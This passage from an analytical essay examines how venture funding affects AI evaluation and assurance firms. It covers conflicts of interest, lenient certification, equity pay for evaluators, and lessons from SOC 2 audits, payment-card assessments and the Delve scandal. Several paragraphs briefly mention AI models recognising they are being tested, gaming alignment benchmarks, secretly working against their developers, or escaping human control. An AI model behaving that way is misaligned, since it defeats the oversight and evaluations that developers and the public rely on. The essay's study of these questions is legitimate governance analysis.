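4. An assessor that fails its clients, or spends months on each, loses them to one that doesn't.
5. When the investors sell, the buyer may be a company that the assessor examines, or that company's rival.

If all of this is true, the maker of Porter, the hotel agent, will get its certificate within days from an assessor with a strong incentive to grant it. A few years later, the developer of the model Porter runs on may own that assessor.

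### How well each step holds

Investor-backed assessors have grown very fast so far. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that Arena's valuation nearly tripled between its first round in May 2025 and its second in January 2026. It had almost doubled again by October. Krishnan reports that Vals's staff tripled in six months. Investors can insist on this pace only if they have enough votes to get their way and their fund depends on a few huge successes. An assessor funded only by a small specialist fund, or by an established certifier like DNV, may face much less pressure.

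The investors' writing supports the idea that growth means doing more evaluations. Li and colleagues praise Vals for delivering results within hours, and Midha looked forward to Arena handling billions of evaluations, which only software could do. But an assessor can also grow by charging a few rich clients a great deal. Felicis, an investor in Arena, describes the world's leading model developers as users of its paid service. Suppose twenty developers supplied $80 million of the $100 million in yearly revenue that Arena reached in June. Each would pay $4 million on average, and Arena would not need to make its work cheap, but it could lose a lot of revenue by offending any of them.

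The claim that clients mostly want a credential is the most doubtful, though it fits some of them well. Krishnan writes that AI developers lack a credible way to demonstrate progress, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results in their model cards, the documents that describe a new model. Midha hoped "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval like the one the American magazine *Good Housekeeping* gives to household products. A developer that wants a seal to show other people would prefer a flattering result to an accurate one.

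Clients who use the result themselves have the opposite interest. A bank choosing between two models to read loan documents gains nothing from a generous score. A developer that lets Arena's visitors try an unreleased model wants to learn the model's faults. When Arena, then called LMArena, announced its first funding in 2025, it offered developers feedback for that purpose. The argument against growth investment is therefore much stronger for certificates like Porter's than for private tests. Even for certificates, the argument would fail if hotel chains could tell strict assessors from lenient ones and refused the lenient ones' certificates, but few chains can tell them apart.

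A strict assessor might lose its clients. Midha listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among Arena's main challenges. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* points out that when a company sells private tests alongside a public ranking, people may suspect it of favoring paying customers even if the scoring is sound.

The pressure to pass a client depends on how many clients the assessor has. If Arena lost one $4 million client, it would lose 4 percent of its revenue. Tickbox, the hypothetical software firm with 18,000 customers paying $25,000 each, would lose less than a hundredth of one percent by failing Porter, so it can easily afford to. But if Tickbox failed one customer in ten and they all left, it would lose $45 million a year. Growing by adding many small customers therefore reduces the pressure to pass any one of them, but creates pressure to lower the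 standard for all of them. Tickbox wouldn't need to make an exception for Porter if almost everyone could meet its standard, or if its software filled in most of the report before anyone had checked the client, as critics accused Delve, a venture-backed compliance start-up, of allowing.

Concern for reputation works against this, but only when somebody would notice bad work. Sacra argues that reputation is close to being Arena's product, and 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* credits the founders with seeing early that independent measurement would become more valuable as models improved. Investors who believe this have reason to keep the assessor honest. Users can notice a silly ranking within days by trying the models, but a worthless safety certificate looks like a good one until a rare harm occurs. Li and colleagues offer Moody's as a model for Vals, yet Moody's had a century-old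 reputation to protect when it gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

The last step, a sale to the wrong buyer, depends on who can afford the price. Arena has to be worth $9.3 billion for its October investors to triple their money. Few companies would pay that for an assessor, but the largest AI developers could. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had raised $122 billion in committed capital, thirteen times as much. Arena could instead list on a stock exchange or sell to a ratings company, and competition authorities might block a sale to a developer. Still, founders who expect to sell to a developer have reason not to embarrass it, even years before anyone makes an offer. LMArena promised a neutral platform "without exclusivity", but that promise would not bind a buyer unless the founders had written it into the company's charter or contracts.

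### Whether investors would notice

Aran and Packin (2025), in *Due Diligence Dilemma*, give reasons to doubt that investors police the quality of an assessor's work, even though an investor that owns a fifth of the firm loses money if a scandal destroys it. The two law professors examine how due diligence, the checking that an investor does before buying shares, failed at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

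FTX raised over $2 billion from investors that included Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed, SoftBank and BlackRock. After FTX collapsed, its new management found that it had lacked proper bookkeeping and controls to protect customers' money. Earlier warning signs included inexperienced financial officers, complaints from former staff and close ties to a trading firm with the same founder. Lightspeed is now a co-lead investor in Arena and, according to Sacra, Sequoia was an early investor in Vals.

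Aran and Packin attribute the failure to competition among investors. In a boom, a fund that asks too many questions loses the deal to a faster one and gets a reputation among founders for being difficult. Funds therefore trust a company because other respected investors have already bought in, a practice Aran and Packin call proxy due diligence. Suppose a careful check misses a serious problem 30 percent of the time. If five funds check independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 400. If four of them rely on the fifth, the chance is still 30 percent, although the list of investors looks just as impressive.

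This can be sensible for the funds. If one of a fund's sixteen investments is a fraud, the fund loses a sixteenth of what it invested, and a single large success will repay that loss many times over. Customers, employees and suppliers can't spread their risk like that, and Aran and Packin argue that these groups wrongly take venture investment as a sign that somebody has checked the company. A hotel chain that trusts Porter's certificate because famous funds own the assessor would make this mistake.

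FTX is an imperfect comparison, because its problem was fraud. An assessor whose tests are too easy may have perfect accounts, and an investor could check those accounts thoroughly without learning anything about the tests. That makes investors even less likely to catch weak assessments than to catch fraud. On the other hand, a fund with a seat on the assessor's board has years to learn how the assessor works, rather than only the weeks before a deal.

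Aran and Packin prefer a voluntary industry code, non-binding guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and prosecutions limited to gross negligence and fraud. They do not recommend strict legal requirements, since start-ups might raise their money elsewhere.

### Shares in both the assessor and the assessed

The two leading ranking companies, Arena and Vals, already have a portfolio conflict. Andreessen Horowitz co-led OpenAI's March 2026 round, which valued it at $852 billion, and UC Investments and Sequoia also invested. All three own part of a company that ranks OpenAI's models. Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments led Arena's first round in May 2025, and Andreessen Horowitz led the Vals round in August 2026, less than five months after investing in OpenAI.

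OpenAI did not disclose how much each investor put in, but if Andreessen Horowitz owned 0.1 percent of the company, its stake would be worth $852 million. A 5 percent rise in OpenAI's share price would add $43 million to that stake, more than the $40 million that all the investors in the August round together put into Vals.

None of the announcements directly discusses this conflict of interest. Krishnan calls Vals "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence" and complains that model developers often produce or run the benchmarks too. He names Andreessen Horowitz as the lead investor without mentioning its holdings in developers. Li and colleagues, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, call Vals an independent scorekeeper and don't mention OpenAI either, although the small print below their post links to a list of the firm's investments, where a reader who knew to look could find the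 conflict.

Arena has said more about neutrality, though mostly about its customers. TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, the notes to a podcast interview with Arena's founders, asks whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest, and says that Arena is backed by the companies it ranks. None of the three is among the investors that Arena has named, so the money is presumably evaluation fees. When researchers accused Arena of favoring large developers, Arena replied that any developer may submit as many models as Arena has capacity to test. It also said it had helped Cohere, a smaller developer, test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. This is a fair answer to the accusation, but it doesn't explain how Arena would handle a request from an owner.

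A fund manager is very unlikely to ask Vals to raise OpenAI's score, because several employees would know, a leak would ruin Vals, and one benchmark would hardly move the price of an $852 billion company.

Quieter kinds of influence are more plausible. Board members have a say in the budget, so they can influence whether the firm spends its next $5 million testing models on spreadsheet work or testing whether they can help with cyberattacks. An investor with shares in several developers gains little when one overtakes another, but could lose on all of them if tests found that all their models were dangerous. The conflict of interest is therefore probably mild for Vals's tests of legal and financial work and more serious for its new frontier risk benchmarks. Vals could reduce it by publishing its investors' stakes in the developers it tests and keeping those investors' board members out of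 decisions about risk testing.

### Lobbying against the laws that would create demand

Strict assurance may never find enough customers unless the law requires it, so an investor in assessors would seem to have a reason to support such laws. Andreessen Horowitz, however, has spent heavily to promote light regulation. Johnston (2026) reports in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, an American campaign group that can spend without limit on elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order intended to undermine state AI laws. Johnston writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the AI industry, and his article surveys 18 of what he considers the firm's most notorious investments, including a company that runs fake social media accounts and several gambling platforms. He argues that light regulation would help the firm's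 profits. His argument concerns those companies, and applying it to assessors is an extrapolation.

If a law requiring audits doubled the value of every share sold in the August Vals round, the investors would gain $40 million between them. If the same law reduced OpenAI's value by 5 percent, Andreessen Horowitz alone would lose $43 million on the same invented stake in OpenAI. It isn't clear that Vals would gain at all, because strict audits involve months of expert work inside a developer, while Vals sells fast automated tests. A law that required only published benchmark scores would suit it better. Krishnan also reports that Vals has supported the Commerce Department and members of Congress working on AI policy.

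Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to Johnston's request for comment, but it has often made its case publicly. Its founders argue that heavy regulation protects big companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, from the small ones that might replace them. The firm wants one national standard instead of fifty state laws, and laws that punish harmful uses of AI rather than control how developers build models.

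The point about small companies has some force. A $450,000 audit would take 4.5 percent of the yearly budget of a start-up that spends $10 million, while OpenAI, with revenue of $2 billion a month in March, took in the price of the audit about every ten minutes. But the objection is weak against audits that apply only to frontier developers, as Brundage and colleagues propose, because companies like Porter's maker would be exempt. The firm's general belief in private evaluators is consistent with its politics. Midha expects the market to demand independent evaluation without a law, as do Li and colleagues.

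Investors in assessors do not all have the same interests. AIUC, though venture-backed, helps fund AVERI's campaign for wider auditing. A fund that owns assessors but no developers would have good commercial reasons to do the same. An investor's lobbying probably depends on what else it owns, which is another reason for assessors to disclose their owners and those owners' other investments.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

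Ownership can also affect assessors personally, because many technology companies pay staff partly in shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem at AI developers. Nearly all their staff, including those who help decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so people whose job is to warn about unsafe models may lose a lot of money by doing it. The essay proposes paying them in cash.

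The most serious objection in the discussion is that shares can make a warning more credible. If an evaluator with $2 million in shares says that a model is too dangerous to release, colleagues can see what the warning costs her. This matters if the main danger is managers ignoring warnings rather than evaluators failing to give them. The essay's author replied that a company should act on the estimated risk, not on how much the messenger seems to be suffering, and that a company that needs such signals has a broken system. The commenter who had raised the objection agreed and still favored cash, but doubted that any company would have a working system soon.

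Other commenters worried about the cost. One estimated that a mid-level engineer at a large AI company earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would take about $600 million more each year. Others replied that few employees evaluate risk. For forty evaluators on that pay, the extra cash would be about $23 million a year.

Companies would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Company leaders and safety staff are the obvious candidates, but one commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee hold ordinary shares. A narrow definition is cheaper, but it leaves out people whose opinions may decide the matter and makes it harder for staff to move in and out of evaluation. One participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then giving them a huge prize. Another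 pointed out that this would exclude anyone without savings and leave the rest open to influence from other people's money. Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be both safe and hugely beneficial.

Shares in an outside assessor give an examiner more reason to pass a client when the firm has few clients. Suppose an examiner holds 0.1% of a firm worth $400 million, or $400,000 in shares, and the value of those shares is proportional to the firm's revenue. If the firm has 200 equal clients and loses one because she failed it, her shares lose about $2,000. If it has only four equal clients, they lose $100,000. Share pay is therefore a bigger problem at a firm that assesses a handful of frontier developers than at a mass-market certifier, where the examiner's more serious temptation is to accept an easy standard for everyone.

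Start-ups would also find it harder than large developers do to pay staff in cash instead of shares. If an assessor with 60 examiners replaced $100,000 of each examiner's yearly share pay with cash, it would need another $6 million a year, or 15 percent of a round the size of Vals's. It would probably have to raise that from investors, who would then own more of the firm. A cheaper compromise would be to replace shares with cash only for the people who sign the reports, and to bar anyone who holds shares from overruling them.

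## The case that venture capital builds assurance capacity

Supporters of venture funding worry more about a shortage of assessors than about lenient ones. They expect laws and developers' own promises to create far more work than a few hundred specialists can do. They say that donors and state governments can't pay for enough new specialists but investors can, and that shares in a young company may attract engineers who would otherwise join an AI developer. Much of the investors' money pays for software that can test an AI system after every change. An assessor with hundreds of customers can do without any one of them, and the owners of an assessor worth a billion dollars would lose a great deal if somebody exposed a false finding.

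Many people who make this case have a financial stake in it. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), which has invested in both AIUC and Apollo Research. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston writes that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone". He compares AI with air travel, which he says billions of people use because they trust it, and with the internet, which needed a cybersecurity industry that he values at $300 billion. Aviation also had compulsory inspections and public crash investigations. Ralston says openly that investors in safety companies are seeking returns and that any benefit to society is a side effect. Kaare Helle of DNV, the Norwegian certifier that invested in Juniper Ventures, calls AI assurance "no longer optional" in safety-critical industries. Griff Bohm, a co-founder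 of Juniper, hopes DNV's expertise will help the fund's start-ups grow.

The fullest version of the argument is a forum post, *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, written partly by staff of AE Studio, a consultancy that planned to launch such firms itself. The post argues that investors would put up more money than donors because they hope to get it back. Successful founders could then become investors or donors themselves, and teams that had worked together would be ready for the next problem. The post predicts that most of the start-ups would fail and a few would matter enormously, which is how venture funds view their investments.

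Ralston thinks markets alone are unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and he wants public money and international cooperation for those. His argument therefore supports venture funding for Porter's assessor more strongly than for the people who test frontier models.

### More work than specialists

Much of the demand for AI assurance comes from governments. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. A Massachusetts bill would add evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). In September, California's governor signed a law setting standards for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems for the public's benefit. He also signed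 a law creating a registry of evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

Developers have also promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for months. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If the five leading developers each hosted four teams of that size year-round, they would need 120 specialists. All 17 developers on the Vals index would need 408, which is probably more than the whole field has now.

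However, a lack of money may not be holding the field back. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said in August that her organization could raise the funds it needed and that the real limit was people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider interview. METR had 35 staff, wanted several times as many, and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. This is strong evidence against the funding argument, because the head of a charity seldom has a reason to say that donations are plentiful.

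METR is also the best known of the nonprofits, and others find it harder to raise money. AVERI, for example, was still well short of its fundraising target in January. Irwin points out that state governments have small budgets, but a state can make developers pay for audits without spending much itself. The shortage of money is therefore partly real, but it seems less severe than the shortage of people.

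### Hiring with shares

Venture funding might still ease the shortage of staff, because start-ups can offer them shares. The LessWrong commenter's estimate implies that a mid-level engineer at a large AI company earns roughly $280,000 a year in cash and $570,000 in shares. METR's top salary is far above the cash part but about $350,000 below the total.

If an assessor worth $400 million, the valuation of Vals, matched the developer's whole package in shares, each engineer would receive about 0.14 percent of the company every year. Ten engineers would receive 1.4 percent a year, which investors would probably accept, but sixty would receive 8.5 percent unless the firm's value rose quickly. Shares can therefore pay for a small team of excellent people more easily than for a large inspection staff. Cautious engineers will also value the shares well below their stated price, since most start-ups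 never reach a good exit.

Recruits add to the field only if they come from outside it, so an assessor that hires from METR or a government institute just moves capacity around. The forum post's answer is that plenty of people care about safety and have good technical skills but aren't suited to independent research, and more safety companies would give them somewhere to work other than an AI developer. Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security and assurance start-ups, says companies from its first group later won contracts with developers including xAI and Anthropic. It planned to take five to ten teams in its second group.

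Some of these companies don't do assessments, though. Juniper's second fund began with Apollo, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs. Alien verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and Workshop builds private AI environments for handling sensitive data. Of the three, only Apollo tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and it raised its seed round to build a monitoring product.

### Testing after every update

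The argument for venture money is strongest for automated testing. Suppose Porter's maker changes the agent every week. An auditor who visits once a year sees one version out of 52. Software could send every new version the same 520 messages asking for other guests' details and report a leak the day it appeared. Building that software takes programmers and months of work before anybody pays for it, and venture funds exist to cover such costs.

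Frontier models are harder to test this way, as Apollo Research, which sells its own monitoring program, acknowledges. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of a finished model fall short. A model may do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally. The risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may recognize that it is being tested. Software can help prevent damage during internal use if the developer installs it early enough, but somebody has to talk to staff and read internal records to judge the company's procedures.

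Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Running such a benchmark every day would not fix this problem.

A program like Apollo's Watcher avoids part of this problem by monitoring agents at real work, where a model that behaves well only in tests may misbehave. It can still detect only what its designers thought to look for. Apollo plans to build products from its research, which suggests a sensible division of labor in which specialists discover new kinds of failure and software then checks for them everywhere. Under this plan, venture money increases the use customers get from each discovery, but the number of discoveries still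 depends on how many specialists the firm employs.

### Companies that test their own systems

Investors are betting that clients will pay outsiders for tests, but clients could run the tests themselves. In *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, Wang (2026), who co-founded the AI company Kaon AI, presents in-house evaluation as the new way to get ahead of competitors. Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* notes that OpenAI and Google now also build testing tools into the platforms on which their customers develop AI products. If Porter runs on one of their models, its maker can write test cases and check the agent without leaving the platform. Sacra expects separate evaluation firms to be left with customers who use several developers' models, harder cases, and oversight of systems already in use.

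In-house testing matters for the quality of outside assessments as well as for sales. Clients who use the results themselves want accurate tests, but they can also most easily do without an outside assessor. A company that needs a certificate to show hotels still needs one. Assessors may therefore lose the customers who want strict testing and keep those who only want to pass.

The largest developers might also set up a shared alternative. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Such a body could hire venture-backed assessors or put them out of business.

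Investors argue that nobody trusts a company's own results. 8VC, which has invested in Vals, compares a developer that reports its own scores to a student sitting "an exam it wrote and studied for". *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that outsiders bring the most independence and a wider range of expertise, such as doctors' and lawyers', and that companies need both in-house and outside testing. But the outsiders in the talk are users, journalists, researchers and well-meaning hackers who report flaws they find. The talk counts OpenAI's own network of red-teamers only as a "second party". It is therefore a good argument against relying on in-house tests, but it only partly supports paying a start-up to do the testing.

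### After the fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and an assessor that depends on investors' money could run out of it. Suppose an assessor spends more than it earns and needs another $40 million next year. If investors value it at $360 million before investing, they would take 10 percent of the company. If prices for such firms have halved, they would take 18 percent. The founders would be unhappy, but the firm would survive. If investors stop buying altogether, the firm would have to dismiss staff or close, and a hotel chain that relied on its certificate for Porter would have nobody to retest the agent.

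Firms that raised money recently, such as Vals, Alice and Arena, can probably live on it for two or three years. An assessor that has to raise money in 2027 is much more exposed, particularly if it does slow work for a few developers and has little revenue.

The forum post describes a related danger. Founders pay attention to whatever their investors care about, so the post argues for investors whose patience matches the length of the research and describes an effort to build a community of them. In the comments, a supporter conceded that venture investors often think less far ahead than they should, even for their own profit. A skeptical commenter pointed out that founders tend to copy their investors' appetite for risk, although an investor has stakes in many companies and a founder has only one.

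But donations may fall at the same time as venture funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. A donor with much of their wealth in AI shares has less to give when those shares fall. Developers that pay for their own assessments may cut them at the same time. Governments, insurers and established certifiers such as DNV are less exposed to the price of AI shares, so a field that also drew on them would be steadier than one that relied on venture funds and donors.

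### Many customers instead of a few donors

Bak-Coleman's main subject is independence. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that wants developers to admit outside evaluators, and concluded that most of its members belong to one network of donors and staff. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and worked for the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would react if oil companies and their evaluators had the same backers, with a charity in between. The test he applies, from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

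METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts other help. Ottenheimer (2026) writes in *METR DFIR Role* that METR worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and used about $400,000 in computing credits donated by OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. Ottenheimer is openly hostile to METR, but he attributes these details to METR's own account.

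Supporters of venture funding can use all of this, although Bak-Coleman doesn't argue for venture funding. If an assessor earns $10 million a year, split equally among four developers, losing one costs it a quarter of its income. If it also sells $40 million of software a year to ordinary businesses, losing that developer costs it 5 percent. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an assessor that wants many customers has to sell something besides frontier evaluations.

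Much then depends on who buys the software. If $5 million of those sales go to the developer that might leave, the assessor could lose 15 percent of its income by offending that developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, would prevent this by barring embedded evaluators from any other significant business with frontier developers. That rule may be awkward for Apollo Research, which has said it will offer its monitoring tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. Some of those could be the developers it evaluates. Apollo could still have many customers if it sold Watcher only to businesses whose models it will never assess.

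Venture funding doesn't remove an assessor from the network that Bak-Coleman describes. He lists Rajiv Dattani as a METR board member, its former chief operating officer, and an early adviser to Transluce. Dattani also co-founded AIUC. If shared staff and backers are the problem, changing an assessor's legal form does little to solve it.

### Reputation and the date of the sale

The reputation argument holds that a high valuation makes an assessor more careful. Arena's investors paid mostly for income that Arena has yet to earn, and it will earn that income only if people keep trusting its rankings. If Arena were proven to have sold a ranking, its owners could lose billions of dollars, far more than any client would pay for a favorable one. The staff of a nonprofit would be ashamed of a false finding, but nobody would lose that much money.

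One weakness in this argument is that investors can sell before errors come to light. A fund that sells its shares in the seventh year loses nothing if a scandal emerges in the ninth, because the buyer bears the loss. A careful buyer would check the quality of past assessments and pay less for a firm that had been lax, but Aran and Packin's account of FTX gives little reason to think buyers check so closely. The argument therefore works best for errors that are discovered quickly, while the people who made them still own the firm.

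The owners of Goodfire, one of the four assessors working at OpenAI, may have valued independence. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that Goodfire refused an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise, which could mean more useful to the world or worth more money. One commenter on the forum post, who works for an AI start-up, expected the opposite choice to be common, reasoning that if advanced AI arrives within a few years, large developers will urgently want safety expertise, so firms should aim to sell to one of them.

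Critics also fear safety-washing, in which a company sells the appearance of safety. The forum post predicts a lot more of it as AI becomes a mainstream worry. It argues that nonprofits and regulators do it too, and that the way to beat it is to found honest companies and find them investors who care about the result. It also supports including people motivated only by money, provided customers can check whether they have delivered what they promised. That condition is hard to meet in assurance, where few buyers can tell a strict assessor from a lenient one. Growth can drive out bad assessors only if someone, such as an insurer or a regulator, checks the assessors' work.

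### Findings a client would rather not see

The reputation argument would be more convincing with examples of venture-backed assessors publishing findings against a client's interest. Rankings provide some weak examples. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third in Vals AI's October 6 index, behind models from Google and Anthropic, less than two months after Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI shareholder, led Vals's funding round. Grok 4.7 came sixth, scoring 55 percent to the leader's 69. But any ranking places some models below others, and Vals hasn't disclosed whether these developers pay it. It is unclear whether a venture-backed assessor has ever lost a client by publishing a safety finding.

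Apollo's work at OpenAI will be a better test, because Apollo has investors, a commercial product and a client whose reputation is at stake. It is examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, though it may report that OpenAI declined to give one.

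Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An unfavorable report from Apollo would show that a venture-backed assessor can publicly criticize an important client, but a favorable one would be hard to interpret because OpenAI's safeguards might simply be good.

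## Does growth pressure turn assurance into a standard product?

If growth pressure turns assurance into a standard product, meaning a largely automated assessment sold in much the same form to many clients, the effect should already be visible in security auditing. Companies have bought security audits by the thousand for more than a decade, and venture funds have spent heavily to make them faster and cheaper. The best-known security audit in the United States produces a SOC 2 report.

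### How a SOC 2 report is made

SOC 2 grew out of a standard that companies were misusing. From 1992, American accountants used a standard called SAS 70 to examine payroll processors and similar firms, so that those firms' customers could rely on the numbers they received. Technology companies began showing SAS 70 reports as proof of good security, although the standard wasn't meant for that. In 2011, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, SOC 1 concerns controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while SOC 2 can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

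A Type I report gives an opinion on whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose Porter's maker says it cuts off a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type I report, the examiner checks that a sensible procedure exists. For a Type II report, the examiner also picks some people who left during the period and compares the dates they left with the dates their access ended. The company describes its own systems and controls, and the examiner judges them against the AICPA's criteria.

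Only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report, and the company being examined pays that firm. The firm gives an opinion and notes any exceptions, but there is no pass mark. An AICPA vice president explained on a Journal of Accountancy podcast why the report is not a certification, though many buyers treat it as one.

Accountants from outside the firm check the signers through peer review, in which a reviewer examines a sample of the firm's work and grades it pass, pass with deficiency or fail. States enforce these reviews through licensing rules. New York has required them of every firm that signs such reports since a 2017 change in the law ended an exemption for firms with fewer than three accountants, according to the New York State Education Department (2026). Delaware requires a review every three years to renew a license.

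Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls, and that until then it can truthfully advertise that it is enrolled. A firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could therefore issue 1,500 before anyone has to review one. Its owners could then set up another firm and get another 18 months. Pearlman works for Lema, which sells software for judging suppliers, but the AICPA itself sets the rule he describes.

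### The software seller and the auditor

Vanta (founded in 2018), Thoropass (2019) and Drata (2020) sell software that connects to a client's systems, collects evidence and tracks which controls still need work. Before such tools, clients sent their auditors dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Investors valued Drata at $2 billion in 2022 and Vanta at $4.15 billion in July 2025, when Vanta had more than 12,000 customers. The $4 billion sale that looked impossible for Hartwell, the hypothetical firm of experts, was thus a realistic aim for a seller of compliance software.

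Venture money went to the software companies rather than the accounting firms that sign the reports, partly because most American states require accountants to own the majority of an accounting firm. Vanta can't sign a SOC 2 report, so it needs auditors to do so. The *Journal of Accountancy* article describes software vendors that have built networks of accounting firms and send clients to them. These firms are often small and sometimes have staff overseas. Some of the marketing refers to thousands of reports a year.

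This changes who has power over the auditor. Suppose a small accounting firm signs 1,000 reports a year at $3,000 each, and one software company refers 800 of those clients. The firm loses $3,000 if it fails a single client, but $2.4 million, or 80 percent of its revenue, if it fails so many that the software company sends its clients elsewhere.

Thoropass, which has raised $98 million, instead paired its software with its own accounting practice. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, reports that clients get an auditor on the first day and that some completed their audits up to 60 percent faster. Its auditors don't depend on another company's referrals, but their colleagues sell the software clients use to prepare for the audit.

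Auditors at established firms were complaining about speed before the Delve scandal broke in March 2026. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the *Journal of Accountancy* that tool vendors were trying to dictate how examiners work without understanding professional standards. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman described cheap reports that were identical except for the client's logo. Both men work for firms that lose business to cheap competitors, so their complaints deserve some skepticism. They also praised the tools, and Linton thought automatic evidence collection had shown examiners a better way to work.

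The advertising supports their account of what clients want. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, another compliance company, ran billboards and an LED truck through New York's Tech Week in June 2026. The message was that your prospective customer has just asked for a SOC 2 report and you don't have one. A company that responds to that pitch is buying a way to close a sale, even if it also learns something about its security.

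### Payment cards and the Heartland breach

The payment card industry controls its assessors more tightly. The big card brands published a common security standard in 2004 and set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The council approves the assessors, reviews samples of their reports and can suspend a firm whose work is poor. The largest merchants and processors must have a yearly assessment. Many use their own trained staff, and those that hire an outside firm choose and pay it themselves.

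Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed its assessment in April 2008. A few months earlier, attackers had broken into its corporate network through a flaw in a web form. They later reached its payment systems and stole data on about 130 million cards before Heartland announced the breach in January 2009. Its chief executive, Robert Carr, complained that the assessors had let the company down. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant processors and argued that no company had ever been compliant when it was breached.

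Visa's defense may be true, but it makes the certificate hard to prove wrong. Investigators who search a breached network will almost always find some requirement the company was neglecting, and nobody searches the networks of companies that were lucky enough to avoid a breach. A yearly assessment also covers only a few weeks of the year.

The assessor was Trustwave, which Singtel, a Singapore telecoms group, agreed to buy in 2015 for about $810 million. Three years later, Heartland's insurers sued Trustwave to recover $30 million, a claim Trustwave disputed. Heartland was a certified processor, and its notorious breach did not prevent a lucrative sale of its assessor. Trustwave sold much besides assessments, and a careful assessor can still miss an intruder. But the case is consistent with the fear that an assessor's owners will sell before its mistakes cost anything.

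### Delve's growth

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 and founded Delve, which sold compliance software it advertised as AI-powered. Delve went through Y Combinator and raised a $3.3 million seed round and, in July 2025, $32 million from investors led by Insight Partners. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) puts its valuation at $300 million. In January 2026 Kaushik emailed most MIT undergraduates to offer $10,000 for a referral that led to Delve's next hire.

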